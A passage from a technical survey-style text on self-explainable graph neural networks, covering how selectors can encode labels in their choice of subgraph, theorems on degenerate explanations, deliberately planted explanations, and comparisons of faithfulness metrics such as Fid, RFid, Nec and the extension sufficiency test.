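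On GOODMotif, SMGNN had a ratio of 1.00 with or without the rule channel, so by this measure its explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones. Yet SMGNN reached 93% accuracy, and the task, recognising a planted shape, is the kind for which the theory predicts explanations that determine the prediction. The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, and ordinary training evidently does not always reach a model with the properties the theorem assumes.

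A linear rule also cannot resolve the example behind the ambiguity theorem. If all nodes have the same features, a triangle and three isolated nodes have the same feature totals, so the rule channel cannot determine whether every node has an edge. The subgraph channel must still do that, and there one edge is still a minimal explanation for either classifier.

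## How the selector can pass the label through its choice

An explanation can be meaningless even when every leak into the predictor is closed. Suppose the predictor receives only R, with raw features and a hard mask. The selector still reads the whole graph, so it can work out the label itself and select a different part of the graph for each label. The predictor then only has to learn which part goes with which label. This is label encoding, in which the choice of subgraph conveys more about the label than the subgraph's own content does. An explanation that carries the label only in this way is degenerate, because it does not show what the model used to infer the label.

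### Punctuation as a code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described this failure in text models and called it degeneration. In its simplest example, the generator selects the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then get every label right by checking which end of the text the word came from. This rationale is short and sufficient for the prediction, as a rationale should be, but the word itself can be irrelevant to the label.

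The selector can also pass the label through punctuation, by choosing a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model of the type that Lei and colleagues introduced. For one review of a beer's appearance, the entire rationale was a full stop, and the model correctly predicted "positive". Liu and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

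The generator can encode the label in its selection only if it can predict the label, so a more capable generator makes the problem worse. Yu and colleagues designed a generator that first predicts the label with an ordinary classifier and then uses that prediction to help select words. They point out that when this generator trains together with an ordinary predictor, it only has to encode the label it has already predicted. For a negative review that compared a beer to swamp water, the generator trained this way selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

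The first-word code doesn't apply directly to graphs, because nodes have no order. A GNN predictor that receives only R can distinguish two selections only if they differ in content or shape. For example, it could distinguish two nodes of different colours, or a single node from a linked pair.

### A digit from one pixel

Experiments on images show how much information a selector's choice can carry. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image, it reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

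To find out how much the pixels themselves revealed, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly selected pixels. A random selection cannot contain a code, so the evaluator had to learn from the pixels' values. On the pixels L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing. The evaluator usually saw about half of each image in training, so it had little practice with single pixels, but one pixel could not identify most digits anyway.

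Selecting one of 784 pixels can convey up to log₂ 784, or 9.6 bits, which is more than the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits. More generally, Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the training objective penalises each selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature. Selecting more features can also convey how certain the label is. There are about 307,000 ways to select two pixels, and the predictor can learn different label probabilities for each pair.

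Two other jointly trained methods selected more pixels but also relied partly on encoding the label in their choice of pixels. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with the evaluator, and BASE-X's fell from 92.8% to 56.9%. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting very few pixels or none.

The results were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X had an accuracy of 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the evaluator. About half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is close to guessing. A doctor who saw only the 75.0% accuracy and the highlighted areas would have had no sign that those areas contained so little evidence.

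### Separating the choice from the content

In these examples the selected word or pixel is obviously irrelevant. In other cases the selection is partly informative, so detecting a code requires a definition that separates what the choice conveys from what the content conveys. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide one. Applied to graphs, it compares two probabilities:

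P( y | e(G) = R ) and P( y | G contains R )

Here y is the label. The first probability is conditioned on the selector having returned R for this graph, and the second only on R being somewhere in the graph, whether or not the selector would choose it. If the two differ for explanations that occur with nonzero probability, the selector is encoding. To explain a model rather than the data, y can be the model's output instead of the true label.

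Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia. If a patient's full record indicates pneumonia, the method selects the patient's height, and otherwise it selects hair colour. Neither is evidence of pneumonia, but knowing which one the method selected is as useful for predicting the diagnosis as having the whole record.

A second example has three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector returns a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Suppose it returns a, and a is 1. Given only the value of a, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when c is 1) and 0.5 (when c is 0). But the selector returns a only when c is 1, so given its choice as well, the probability is 0.9.

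The table compares this selector with three others. Each row shows the probability of the label that the explanation supports. The last row has two equally common labels, as in a graph example discussed later.

| What the selector returns | Before seeing anything | From the content | From content and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| a or b, depending on c | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
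| c, together with a or b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One of two nodes that are in every graph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first and third selectors don't encode. The second does, even though its content is relevant. The fourth gives a degenerate explanation. When a selector doesn't encode, the selected values account for everything the explanation reveals about the label, which Puli and colleagues describe as "what you see is what you get."

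The second selector is an example of what Puli and colleagues call marginal encoding, in which the explanation omits a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If the patient's level of troponin is abnormal, which is a sign of heart injury, heart scans are relevant. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows only the relevant image hides the role of troponin. In synthetic data where one feature always determined which others mattered, three jointly trained methods selected that feature only 24% to 62% of the time.

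Explanations can omit such a switch even when a model is told to include it. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and select all the words it had relied on. The reviews had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by a sentence that either left the two adjectives in place or swapped them. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which one that was.

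Other codes use content that seems to support the label but is not the real evidence. In a review that says "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector could read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, and then select "terrible". "Terrible" is usually a stronger sign of a negative review, but here it describes the day. The explanation would look convincing to someone who saw only that word.

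*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) makes a related distinction between label leakage, where the selection encodes the label, and feature leakage, where it encodes the values of features left out. The coin-flip selector leaks a feature, because we can tell that c is 1 when it returns a.

### How a code can start in clean data

A selector can develop a code even when the data contain no misleading pattern. Suppose every review contains both a full stop and a comma, so neither is evidence for a label. Early in training, the selector happens to choose the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. If the two labels are equally common, 60% of the reviews in which it selects a full stop are positive. The predictor can use this to lower its average cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.67. The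 selector can then lower the loss further by choosing the full stop more often for positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern for the predictor, and this can continue until the selected token always reveals the label.

Liu and colleagues describe this mechanism in terms of probabilities. A full stop is independent of the label in the original data, but it may depend on the label in the data the predictor receives, because the selector chooses which full stops to pass on. Earlier work treated the two distributions as the same.

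To test whether predictors learn from such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained one on fragments of beer aroma reviews. A selector picked the fragments, about 10% of each text, without regard to the label. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data but did poorly on new reviews. The fragments apparently contained little real evidence, since a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% accuracy on them.

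This experiment shows that a predictor will readily use accidental patterns, but it does not show that the selector had developed a code. The gap between training and new data suggests that the predictor had partly memorised the fragments. The 58% figure may also understate how much the fragments reveal about the label, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. By contrast, a selector that has learned a code also applies it to new texts, so accuracy on new data stays high and does not reveal the problem.

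Liu and colleagues also tested a graph version of the model. On BA-2Motifs it reached 95% accuracy, but its selections overlapped only slightly with the planted house or cycle (an F1 score of 36%). The selector could be encoding the label in its choice, but the low overlap doesn't prove this, because part of a shape may be enough to identify it.

### The red-blue-green-violet dataset

Azzolin and colleagues designed a graph dataset in which a code is easy to recognise. Each of the 5,000 graphs has up to 100 red and blue nodes with random links, plus one green and one violet node that are not linked to anything. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. Every graph contains the green and violet nodes, so their presence reveals nothing about the label. Yet the following model is always right:

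e(G) = the green node if red ≥ blue, and the violet node if blue > red

g(R) = negative if R is the green node, and positive if R is the violet node

For a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the selector compares the two counts and returns the green node, and the predictor then outputs "negative". The predictor is closed because it receives only that node. But the selector does all the counting, and the explanation contains none of the nodes it counted. A user who looked at many of these explanations would conclude that green nodes make a graph negative and violet nodes make it positive.

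If the selector and the predictor both swap green and violet, the model makes exactly the same predictions. Two perfectly accurate models can therefore give the same explanation for opposite labels, so the link between colour and label is a convention that the selector and predictor learn together during training.

The selector can use a similar code when a model labels individual nodes. If each node's label depends on whether it has more red or blue neighbours, the selector can count the neighbours and again return a green or violet node.

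### The anchor-set theorem

The green and violet nodes are an example of what Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set: one node for each label, with all of these nodes present in every graph. They prove that several common training losses are as low as they can be when the selector uses an anchor set as a code. The theorem covers GSAT, LRI, CAL, SMGNN and GMT-lin, and it makes four assumptions:

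- The graph fully determines the label.
- The data has an anchor set.
- The scores are hard, as in the theorem about minimal explanations.
- The selector always selects at least one node.

Under these assumptions, the selector can return the anchor node for the correct label and the predictor can map each anchor node to its label, and together they reach the lowest possible average loss. The loss is averaged over the whole data distribution, so more training data of the same kind would not remove the problem.

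With node scores, GSAT's loss is the cross-entropy plus β times its usual penalty, summed over nodes instead of edges. The proof shows that neither term can be lower. The model always predicts the correct label with full confidence, so the cross-entropy is zero. Every unselected node has a score of r and adds nothing to the penalty. The one selected node has a score of 1 and adds ln(1/r), so the total loss is β × ln(1/r). Since the selector must select at least one node, no other selection has a smaller penalty.

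A real network can implement this predictor with one linear layer that compares the two anchor nodes' scores. With r = 0.5, the selected anchor scores 1 and the other scores 0.5. If the layer multiplies the difference by 20, its logit is 10 or −10, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.99995. Larger weights bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

The proof for SMGNN is similar because SMGNN's size term is also smallest when the selector returns one node. CAL has no size term, and its head for the complement can ignore its input, so CAL's loss reaches zero with the code. The loss would also reach zero with a perfect selection of the real evidence, so it doesn't favor either one.

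In GSAT and SMGNN, by contrast, the code receives a lower penalty than the real evidence if that evidence takes up more than one node. The table shows GSAT's penalty before it is multiplied by β. The last row is for the graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, where a prime implicant explanation needs 40 red nodes.

| Selected part | Nodes | Penalty at r = 0.5 | Penalty at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
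| An anchor node | 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| A house or a five-node cycle | 5 | 3.47 | 1.78 |
| Enough red nodes to fix the label | 40 | 27.73 | 14.27 |

All three selections allow a perfect prediction, so the cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between them. At r = 0.5, selecting a five-node pattern instead of an anchor node adds 2.77 to the penalty. If β is 1 divided by the number of nodes and the graph has 25 nodes, the loss rises by 0.11, as much as if the probability of the correct label had fallen from 1 to 0.90.

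The assumption that the selector always selects something matters because GSAT's unselected nodes still reach the predictor, so a model can select nothing, avoid the penalty altogether and still predict well. This probably happened on RedBlueNodes. In SMGNN, an empty selection can be part of the code, since the selector can pick one node for negative graphs and none for positive ones.

The theorem also doesn't require the predictor to be correct on every fragment it might receive, which the earlier result about minimal explanations in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* assumed. A graph with only the violet node has equal numbers of red and blue nodes (zero), so its true label is negative, but the predictor outputs "positive" for it. The green node alone does have the correct label and is a minimal explanation for negative graphs, although the selector never uses it to infer anything.

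Selector stability would rule out any code based on an anchor set. Deleting every red and blue node from a graph leaves only the green and violet nodes. Given this remaining graph, a stable selector would have to return the green node if the original graph was negative and the violet node if it was positive. No selector can do this, because the remaining graph is the same in both cases.

A stable selector can still do some label encoding. Suppose a selector returns a molecule's nitro group if there is one, and otherwise a particular carbon atom. Deleting unselected parts of the molecule doesn't change the selection, so the selector is stable. But when it returns the carbon atom, the predictor can infer that the molecule has no nitro group, even though the atom itself carries no information about nitro groups.

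### Codes made of larger subgraphs

Many datasets have no anchor set. If all nodes have the same features, for instance, the predictor cannot tell one isolated node from another. Azzolin and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to codes made of subgraphs, which don't have to appear in every graph. Each label has its own group of subgraphs. No subgraph belongs to two groups, and every graph contains at least one subgraph from its label's group. The selector returns the smallest such subgraph it can find, and the predictor outputs the label whose group contains that subgraph.

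The second theorem compares this code with a model that selects the true explanation, such as the planted shape. If no subgraph in a label's group is larger than the true explanation for that label, the code's average loss is no higher than the true explanation's for all five models. Both the code and the true explanation give perfect predictions, so the proof again compares how many nodes are selected.

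Suppose the task is to distinguish houses from five-node cycles and all nodes have the same features. The selector could return a single node if the graph contains a house and a linked pair if it contains a cycle. Every graph contains both single nodes and linked pairs, so neither is evidence for a label. At r = 0.5, GSAT's penalty is 0.69 for the single node and 1.39 for the linked pair, compared with 3.47 for either full shape.

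The theorem depends only on the size of the true explanation, so it also holds with another kind of explanation in its place, such as a pattern that only happens to accompany the label in the data. The penalties favour whichever explanation is smaller. If the real evidence is a single atom, a code has no size advantage.

Both theorems show that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Other solutions can have an equally low loss, and gradient descent may stop at one with a higher loss. A selector must also infer the label from the whole graph before it can encode it. How often codes appear in practice therefore has to be measured.

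### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses, but chose settings that favoured small explanations where this did not reduce accuracy much. They then applied the extension sufficiency test, which rejects an explanation if deleting parts of the complement changes the prediction. SST2P is a version of SST2 in which every sentence has exactly one comma and one full stop. Both punctuation marks are unlinked nodes with fixed features, so they carry no information about sentiment.

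The table shows averages over several training runs. The descriptions of what the models selected come from individual runs that Azzolin and colleagues examined.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected explanations | Typical selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue-green-violet | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | One red or one blue node |
| Red-blue-green-violet | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node or one blue node |
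| Red-blue-green-violet | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Carbon and nitrogen atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Carbon and hydrogen atoms |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation or common words |
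| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

The table omits DIR on MNISTsp and MUTAG because DIR did not learn those tasks well enough for its explanations to be worth testing. In seven of the ten remaining cases, the test rejected about half or more of the explanations.

The clearest codes appeared on the red-blue-green-violet dataset. In the SMGNN run, the model selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones. The theorems don't cover DIR because it always keeps a fixed share of the nodes. But when Azzolin and colleagues reduced this share from 50% to 1%, about one node, DIR's accuracy fell by only two points. In the run they examined, DIR selected the violet node for negative graphs and usually a single blue node for positive ones.

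On the same dataset, GSAT selects a red node for negative graphs and a blue node for positive graphs, which looks more sensible. Almost every graph contains both colours, so the selector's choice of colour reveals the label far more than the colour's presence in the graph does. This counts as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition. The predictor may not have relied on the code, because unselected nodes kept a weight of about 0.3, so it could have compared the colours itself. Either way, one selected node doesn't show that the model compared two totals.

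On the handwritten digits, GSAT's explanations matched the digits with an average AUC of 83%, while SMGNN's averaged 43%, which is worse than random scores would get. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GSAT used its standard settings while SMGNN's penalties were 100 times heavier than in its standard training.

Some of SMGNN's rejected explanations on the digits may not encode the label in the choice of nodes. Its scores sometimes fell close to zero for every node, and the researchers rescaled them before deciding which nodes to count as selected. The highlighted background could therefore have had only slightly higher scores than the digit, and the label may have leaked through the soft mask instead of through the choice. The same could have happened with GSAT on MUTAG, where unselected atoms have a weight of about 0.7. In these cases, the test shows that the prediction depends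 on the complement, but not how.

The explanations for molecules are also harder to judge by eye. Single carbon, hydrogen or nitrogen atoms are little evidence of whether a molecule causes mutations, and SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for molecules with opposite labels. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know enough about the task to tell from the pictures alone whether these explanations are faithful.

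The best results show that ordinary training can avoid degenerate explanations. On SST2P, SMGNN highlighted emotional words, and the test rejected few of its explanations. On the digits, GSAT found nearly all the relevant patches. GSAT's perfect score on SST2P is less impressive because all its relevance scores were close to 1, so the explanation was the entire sentence and the test had no complement to delete.

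DIR's explanations on SST2P included commas and full stops for negative sentences. Both appear in every sentence with the same features, so they can convey sentiment only through whether DIR selects them. For positive sentences, DIR often selected common words with little meaning of their own. These words are weaker evidence that DIR encodes the label in its selection, because their features can already reflect the rest of the sentence, as in SST2.

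Azzolin and colleagues conclude that the person training a model has little control over whether it learns a degenerate explanation. The same model can give good explanations on one dataset and degenerate ones on another, and its accuracy doesn't show which it has given.

### Planted explanations and sensitive attributes

Someone who controls the training can also produce degenerate explanations on purpose. Azzolin and colleagues chose irrelevant nodes as the explanation for each label, such as background patches for digits and punctuation for sentences, and trained models to return them. On correctly classified graphs, the models' explanations matched the chosen nodes with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

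The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, with an F1 score of 59%. SST2P's test sentences are shorter than its training sentences, and on validation sentences similar to the training data the F1 score was 96.5%. Even on the test sentences, the model gave commas and full stops nearly the highest possible scores and lowered the scores of the words it needed.

Planting the explanations had little effect on accuracy in most cases. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training, followed by accuracy with planted explanations.

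| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-blue-green-violet | 100.0% → 99.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| MNISTsp | 94.7% → 93.8% | 41.8% → 94.7% | 89.9% → 95.3% |
| MUTAG | 80.6% → 79.6% | 76.1% → 77.5% | 79.2% → 78.2% |
| SST2P | 84.0% → 82.6% | 84.3% → 82.3% | 83.1% → 82.8% |

Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and DIR and SMGNN became more accurate on the digits. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the label can help a model learn. This is plausible because the predictor's task is then much easier than recognising a digit from part of an image. But the two groups of models differed in other training settings, so the encoding may not account for the whole improvement.

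For a user, the greatest risk is a model that relies on a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, while its explanations show something harmless. The selector can infer the label from the attribute, leave the attribute out of R, and pass the label to the predictor through its choice of R. The attribute then still affects the decision, but a user who inspects the predictor's input would not find it.

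An explanation made of punctuation would make an attentive user suspicious, but a planted explanation can also look right. In the experiment where coloured corner patches stood in for a protected attribute, the explanations showed the digit and left out the patches. Training a model to match human explanations therefore doesn't ensure that it relies only on what its explanations show.

This manipulation requires control over training, which an outside attacker would not normally have. A company that sells predictions has that control, and its customers may see only the predictions and explanations.

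## Tests of whether a prediction rests on its subgraph

Someone who sees only a model's predictions and explanations can still test sufficiency and necessity by changing the input graph and running the model again. Researchers have based about a dozen metrics on this idea. The metrics often disagree, and an explanation can pass most of them even if it is unrelated to how the model inferred the label.

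### Allowed changes and measures of change

Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that nearly all the metrics fit the template of Suf and Nec. The metrics differ in which changes to the graph they allow and how they measure the resulting change in the output. Fid− ("fidelity minus") deletes everything outside the explanation and measures how much the probability of the predicted label changes. Suppose the explanation for nitromethane is its nitro group, and the model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9. If the probability is 0.7 for the nitro group alone, Fid− is 0.2. Fid+ deletes the explanation instead. If the probability is 0.3 for the other four bonds, Fid+ is 0.6. A faithful explanation should have a low Fid− and a high Fid+.

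*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) introduced robust versions of the fidelity measures, called RFid− and RFid+. RFid− deletes a random part of the complement, RFid+ deletes a random part of the explanation, and both average the result over many draws. In the paper's experiments, each edge had a 10% chance of deletion, so the altered graph stayed close to the original.

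| Metric | Tests for | Allowed changes | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Delete the whole complement | Probability of the predicted label |
| RFid− | Sufficiency | Delete random edges of the complement | Probability of the predicted label |
| Unfaithfulness | Sufficiency | Set the complement's features to zero | KL divergence |
| Probability of sufficiency | Sufficiency | Delete the complement, or weight it by its relevance scores | Whether the label stays the same |
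| Complement swap | Sufficiency | Replace the complement with another graph's | Difference between label distributions |
| Extension sufficiency test (EST) | Sufficiency | Delete any nodes and edges of the complement | Largest change found |
| Fid+ | Necessity | Delete the whole explanation | Probability of the predicted label |
| RFid+ | Necessity | Delete random edges of the explanation | Probability of the predicted label |
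| Probability of necessity | Necessity | Delete the explanation | Whether the label changes |
| Nec | Necessity | Delete a fixed number of explanation edges | Difference between label distributions |
| Counterfactual fidelity | Response to the scores | Replace all relevance scores with random ones | Change in the predictor's output |

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) expresses the two "probability" metrics as percentages of graphs. Other metric names refer to more than one formula. For instance, the Fid− of Christiansen and colleagues compares the correctness of the two predictions, so a change from one wrong label to another counts as no change. Counterfactual fidelity also requires the raw relevance scores, which an outside auditor may not have.

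### Why metrics rank models differently

Two metrics for the same property can give the same explanation the best and worst possible scores. To prove this, Azzolin and colleagues take an explanation that gets a perfect score on one metric because none of that metric's changes to the graph alter the model's output. If any other graph contains the same explanation but gets a different output, a second metric that tests only that graph can give the explanation the worst possible score.

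The result also depends on how the change in prediction is measured. Suppose a model's probabilities for three labels change from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4). Fid− is zero because the predicted label and its probability don't change, but the sum of absolute differences is 0.8 and the KL divergence is infinite.

To see how much this matters, Azzolin and colleagues scored three models on Motif2 with two versions of Suf. One version deleted random edges from the complement. The other also replaced the complement with another graph's. The table shows each model's normalised Suf (higher is better) and rank.

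| Model | Familiar bases, swap and delete | Familiar bases, delete only | New bases, swap and delete | New bases, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81% (1st) | 82% (2nd) | 83% (2nd) | 88% (1st) |
| GSAT | 78% (2nd) | 84% (1st) | 76% (3rd) | 79% (3rd) |
| CIGA | 65% (3rd) | 73% (3rd) | 85% (1st) | 86% (2nd) |

On familiar bases, either LECI or GSAT comes first, depending only on which changes are allowed. On new bases, the same choice determines whether CIGA or LECI comes first. These gaps are only two or three points, about the size of the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that one model is better. CIGA's rise from last place on familiar bases to first on new ones is much larger. On the coloured digits of CMNIST, the ranking stayed the same under all four conditions.

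Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank, for example, could choose lenient settings for its metric without disclosing them and lead customers to trust its explanations too much. For high-stakes uses, they recommend strict settings that test every kind of change to the input and use a measure that covers the whole label distribution. Testing only deletions may be enough where nobody is likely to tamper with the input.

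### Why common necessity metrics ignore padding

An explanation can contain many irrelevant edges alongside the ones that matter. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the number of irrelevant edges does not affect the explanation's necessity score, whether measured by Fid+, RFid+ or the probability of necessity.

Fid+ can fail to penalise irrelevant edges in an explanation. If a one-layer GNN labels the first node in a line of nodes, only the second node can send it a message. The ideal explanation is therefore just the edge between these two nodes, while an explanation with every edge in the line is mostly irrelevant. Deleting either explanation cuts the first node off from its neighbour, so both get the same Fid+.

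RFid+ deletes each explanation edge independently with probability κ. If r of these edges matter, the chance of deleting at least one of them is 1 − (1 − κ)ʳ, which does not depend on the size of the explanation. For example, if only the two N–O bonds of nitromethane matter and κ is 0.3, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, whether the explanation is those two bonds or the whole molecule.

Nec avoids this by deleting a fixed number of edges, b. With b = 1, the deletion always removes an N–O bond if the explanation contains only N–O bonds, but does so only two times in six if the explanation contains the whole molecule. If b is instead a fixed share of the explanation, adding irrelevant edges also increases the number of deletions, which largely cancels the drop in the chance of removing a relevant edge. If b is a share of the input graph, the score depends on how many edges lie outside the explanation.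 For example, if an explanation has one relevant and one irrelevant edge and b is 10% of the graph, the relevant edge is deleted half the time in a graph with 10 edges, but always in a graph with 20. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

They compared the two metrics on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first keeping the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%.

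| Metric | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| RFid+ | 18% | 21% |
| Nec | 54% | 34% |

The larger explanation gets a slightly better RFid+ but a much worse Nec. The deletion budget for Nec here was 30% of the average graph, enough to remove nearly all of a typical small explanation but only a third of a large one. This makes the contrast unusually strong, but Nec also tended to fall as explanations grew at budgets of 3% to 10%, for both GSAT and LECI.

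### Comparison with random subgraphs

If a model's predictions hardly change when parts of the input graph are deleted, any subgraph gets a good sufficiency score. Christiansen and colleagues therefore compared the explanations of self-explainable GNNs with random subgraphs of the same size. Their 2023 study was an early check on the claim that such models are faithful by design, and covered GISST and three prototype-based models (ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN).

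The table gives GISST's score followed by the score of random subgraphs. Lower is better for unfaithfulness and Fid−, and higher is better for Fid+.

| Dataset | Unfaithfulness | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| BaMS | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 |

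On BBBP, GISST's explanations did worse than random subgraphs on all three metrics. On BA-2Motifs, they were clearly more sufficient than random subgraphs but no more necessary. These results are rough because GISST's Fid− on BBBP varied by 0.25 between runs and each MUTAG test set had only about 19 molecules.

The prototype models show more clearly why the random-subgraph baseline is needed. ProtGNN's unfaithfulness on MUTAG was 0.00, the best possible score, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00. One version of PIGNN classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly, yet deleting its explanations changed whether the prediction was correct in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% when random subgraphs were deleted.

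Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate a prototype into a subgraph. This cannot explain why GISST's explanations are unfaithful, because GISST has no prototypes. Its soft mask and its readout over all nodes are more likely causes.

### Testing a degenerate explanation by hand

The random baseline can show that an explanation is no better than chance, but it doesn't reveal label encoding. A graph with four red nodes, three blue, one green and one violet illustrates which tests do. The idealised model from the red-blue-green-violet dataset has a selector that returns the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. Here it returns the green node, and the predictor outputs "negative".

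| Test | Altered graph | Red | Blue | Selected node | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original graph | 4 | 3 | Green | Negative |
| Complement removal | Green node alone | 0 | 0 | Green | Negative |
| Edge removal | All nodes, fewer edges | 4 | 3 | Green | Negative |
| Complement swap | Green node with the complement of another negative graph | 6 | 2 | Green | Negative |
| EST | Green node, violet node and one blue node | 0 | 1 | Violet | Positive |

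Complement removal, the test in Fid−, leaves zero red and zero blue nodes, so there are still at least as many red as blue. Edge removal, the test in RFid−, doesn't change the counts. The complement swap that Azzolin and colleagues used in 2026 also fails, because it takes the new complement from a graph with the same label. Every negative graph has at least as many red nodes as blue, so no such swap can change the prediction.

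A necessity test doesn't detect the code either. If someone deletes the green node, the predictor receives neither of the two nodes it uses and outputs a probability of 0.5, so the green node counts as necessary as well as sufficient under Fid+ and Fid−. Azzolin and colleagues point out that necessity metrics generally have this problem when used to detect codes. Deleting the green node changes the output because the predictor uses that node, even though the node doesn't reveal how the selector inferred the label.

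The extension sufficiency test, or EST, allows every graph between the explanation and the full input:

EST(R, G) = largest d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all graphs G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

In the example, one of these graphs has the green node, the violet node and one blue node. Blue nodes now outnumber red ones, so the selector returns the violet node and the prediction flips.

Checking every such graph takes too long for most inputs, so Azzolin and colleagues sample a fixed number of them, called the budget. Each trial has four steps:

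- Keep every node and edge of the explanation.
- Keep each other node with probability 0.5, along with the edges between the nodes that remain.
- Keep each of those edges with probability 0.5, unless it belongs to the explanation.
- Run the whole model, selector included, on the result and record how much the output changed.

EST returns the largest change across all trials. An average would hide rare failures, because a label that flips in one trial out of 50 would raise it by only 0.02. In the nine-node example, the eight nodes outside the explanation can be kept or dropped in 256 ways, and 29 of these change the prediction to "positive". A single trial has an 11% chance of producing one of the 29, and 50 trials have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one.

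If EST could check every graph, it would accept an explanation exactly when no deletion from the complement changes the label. Azzolin and colleagues use this to show that EST would accept all prime implicant explanations and reject any minimal explanation that is not a prime implicant, such as the green node.

### The benchmark on unfaithful explanations

Before 2026, researchers usually checked these metrics against planted shapes or gradually randomised explanations. Azzolin and colleagues used explanations they knew to be unfaithful, from the models they had trained to return irrelevant nodes. The rejection ratio is the share of explanations that a metric rejects. Under a sufficiency metric, an explanation is rejected if at least one allowed change alters the prediction. An output close to 50–50 also counts as altered. Under a necessity metric, an explanation is rejected if a change leaves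 the prediction the same. Each metric was allowed up to 50 changes per graph.

The table shows the range across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. Higher values are better because all the explanations were unfaithful. A dash means the explanations had no edges to delete.

| Metric | Red-blue-green-violet | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| RFid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
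| Complement swap | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| RFid+ | – | 61–75% | 61–65% | – |
| Nec | – | 44–55% | 53–57% | – |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

EST was the only metric without a very poor result on any dataset, though it was not the best in every case. The figures for RFid− are slightly uncertain because Azzolin and colleagues describe deleting each complement edge with probability 0.9. They cite Zheng and colleagues for this value, but in the original metric 0.9 is the probability of keeping an edge. Either the description is reversed or the benchmark deleted far more edges than the original metric does.

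A high rejection ratio is useful only if the metric also accepts good explanations. To check this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to return everything relevant to the task: all the red nodes of a negative graph, all the blue nodes of a positive one, or a whole digit with its surroundings. For these models, a lower rejection ratio is better.

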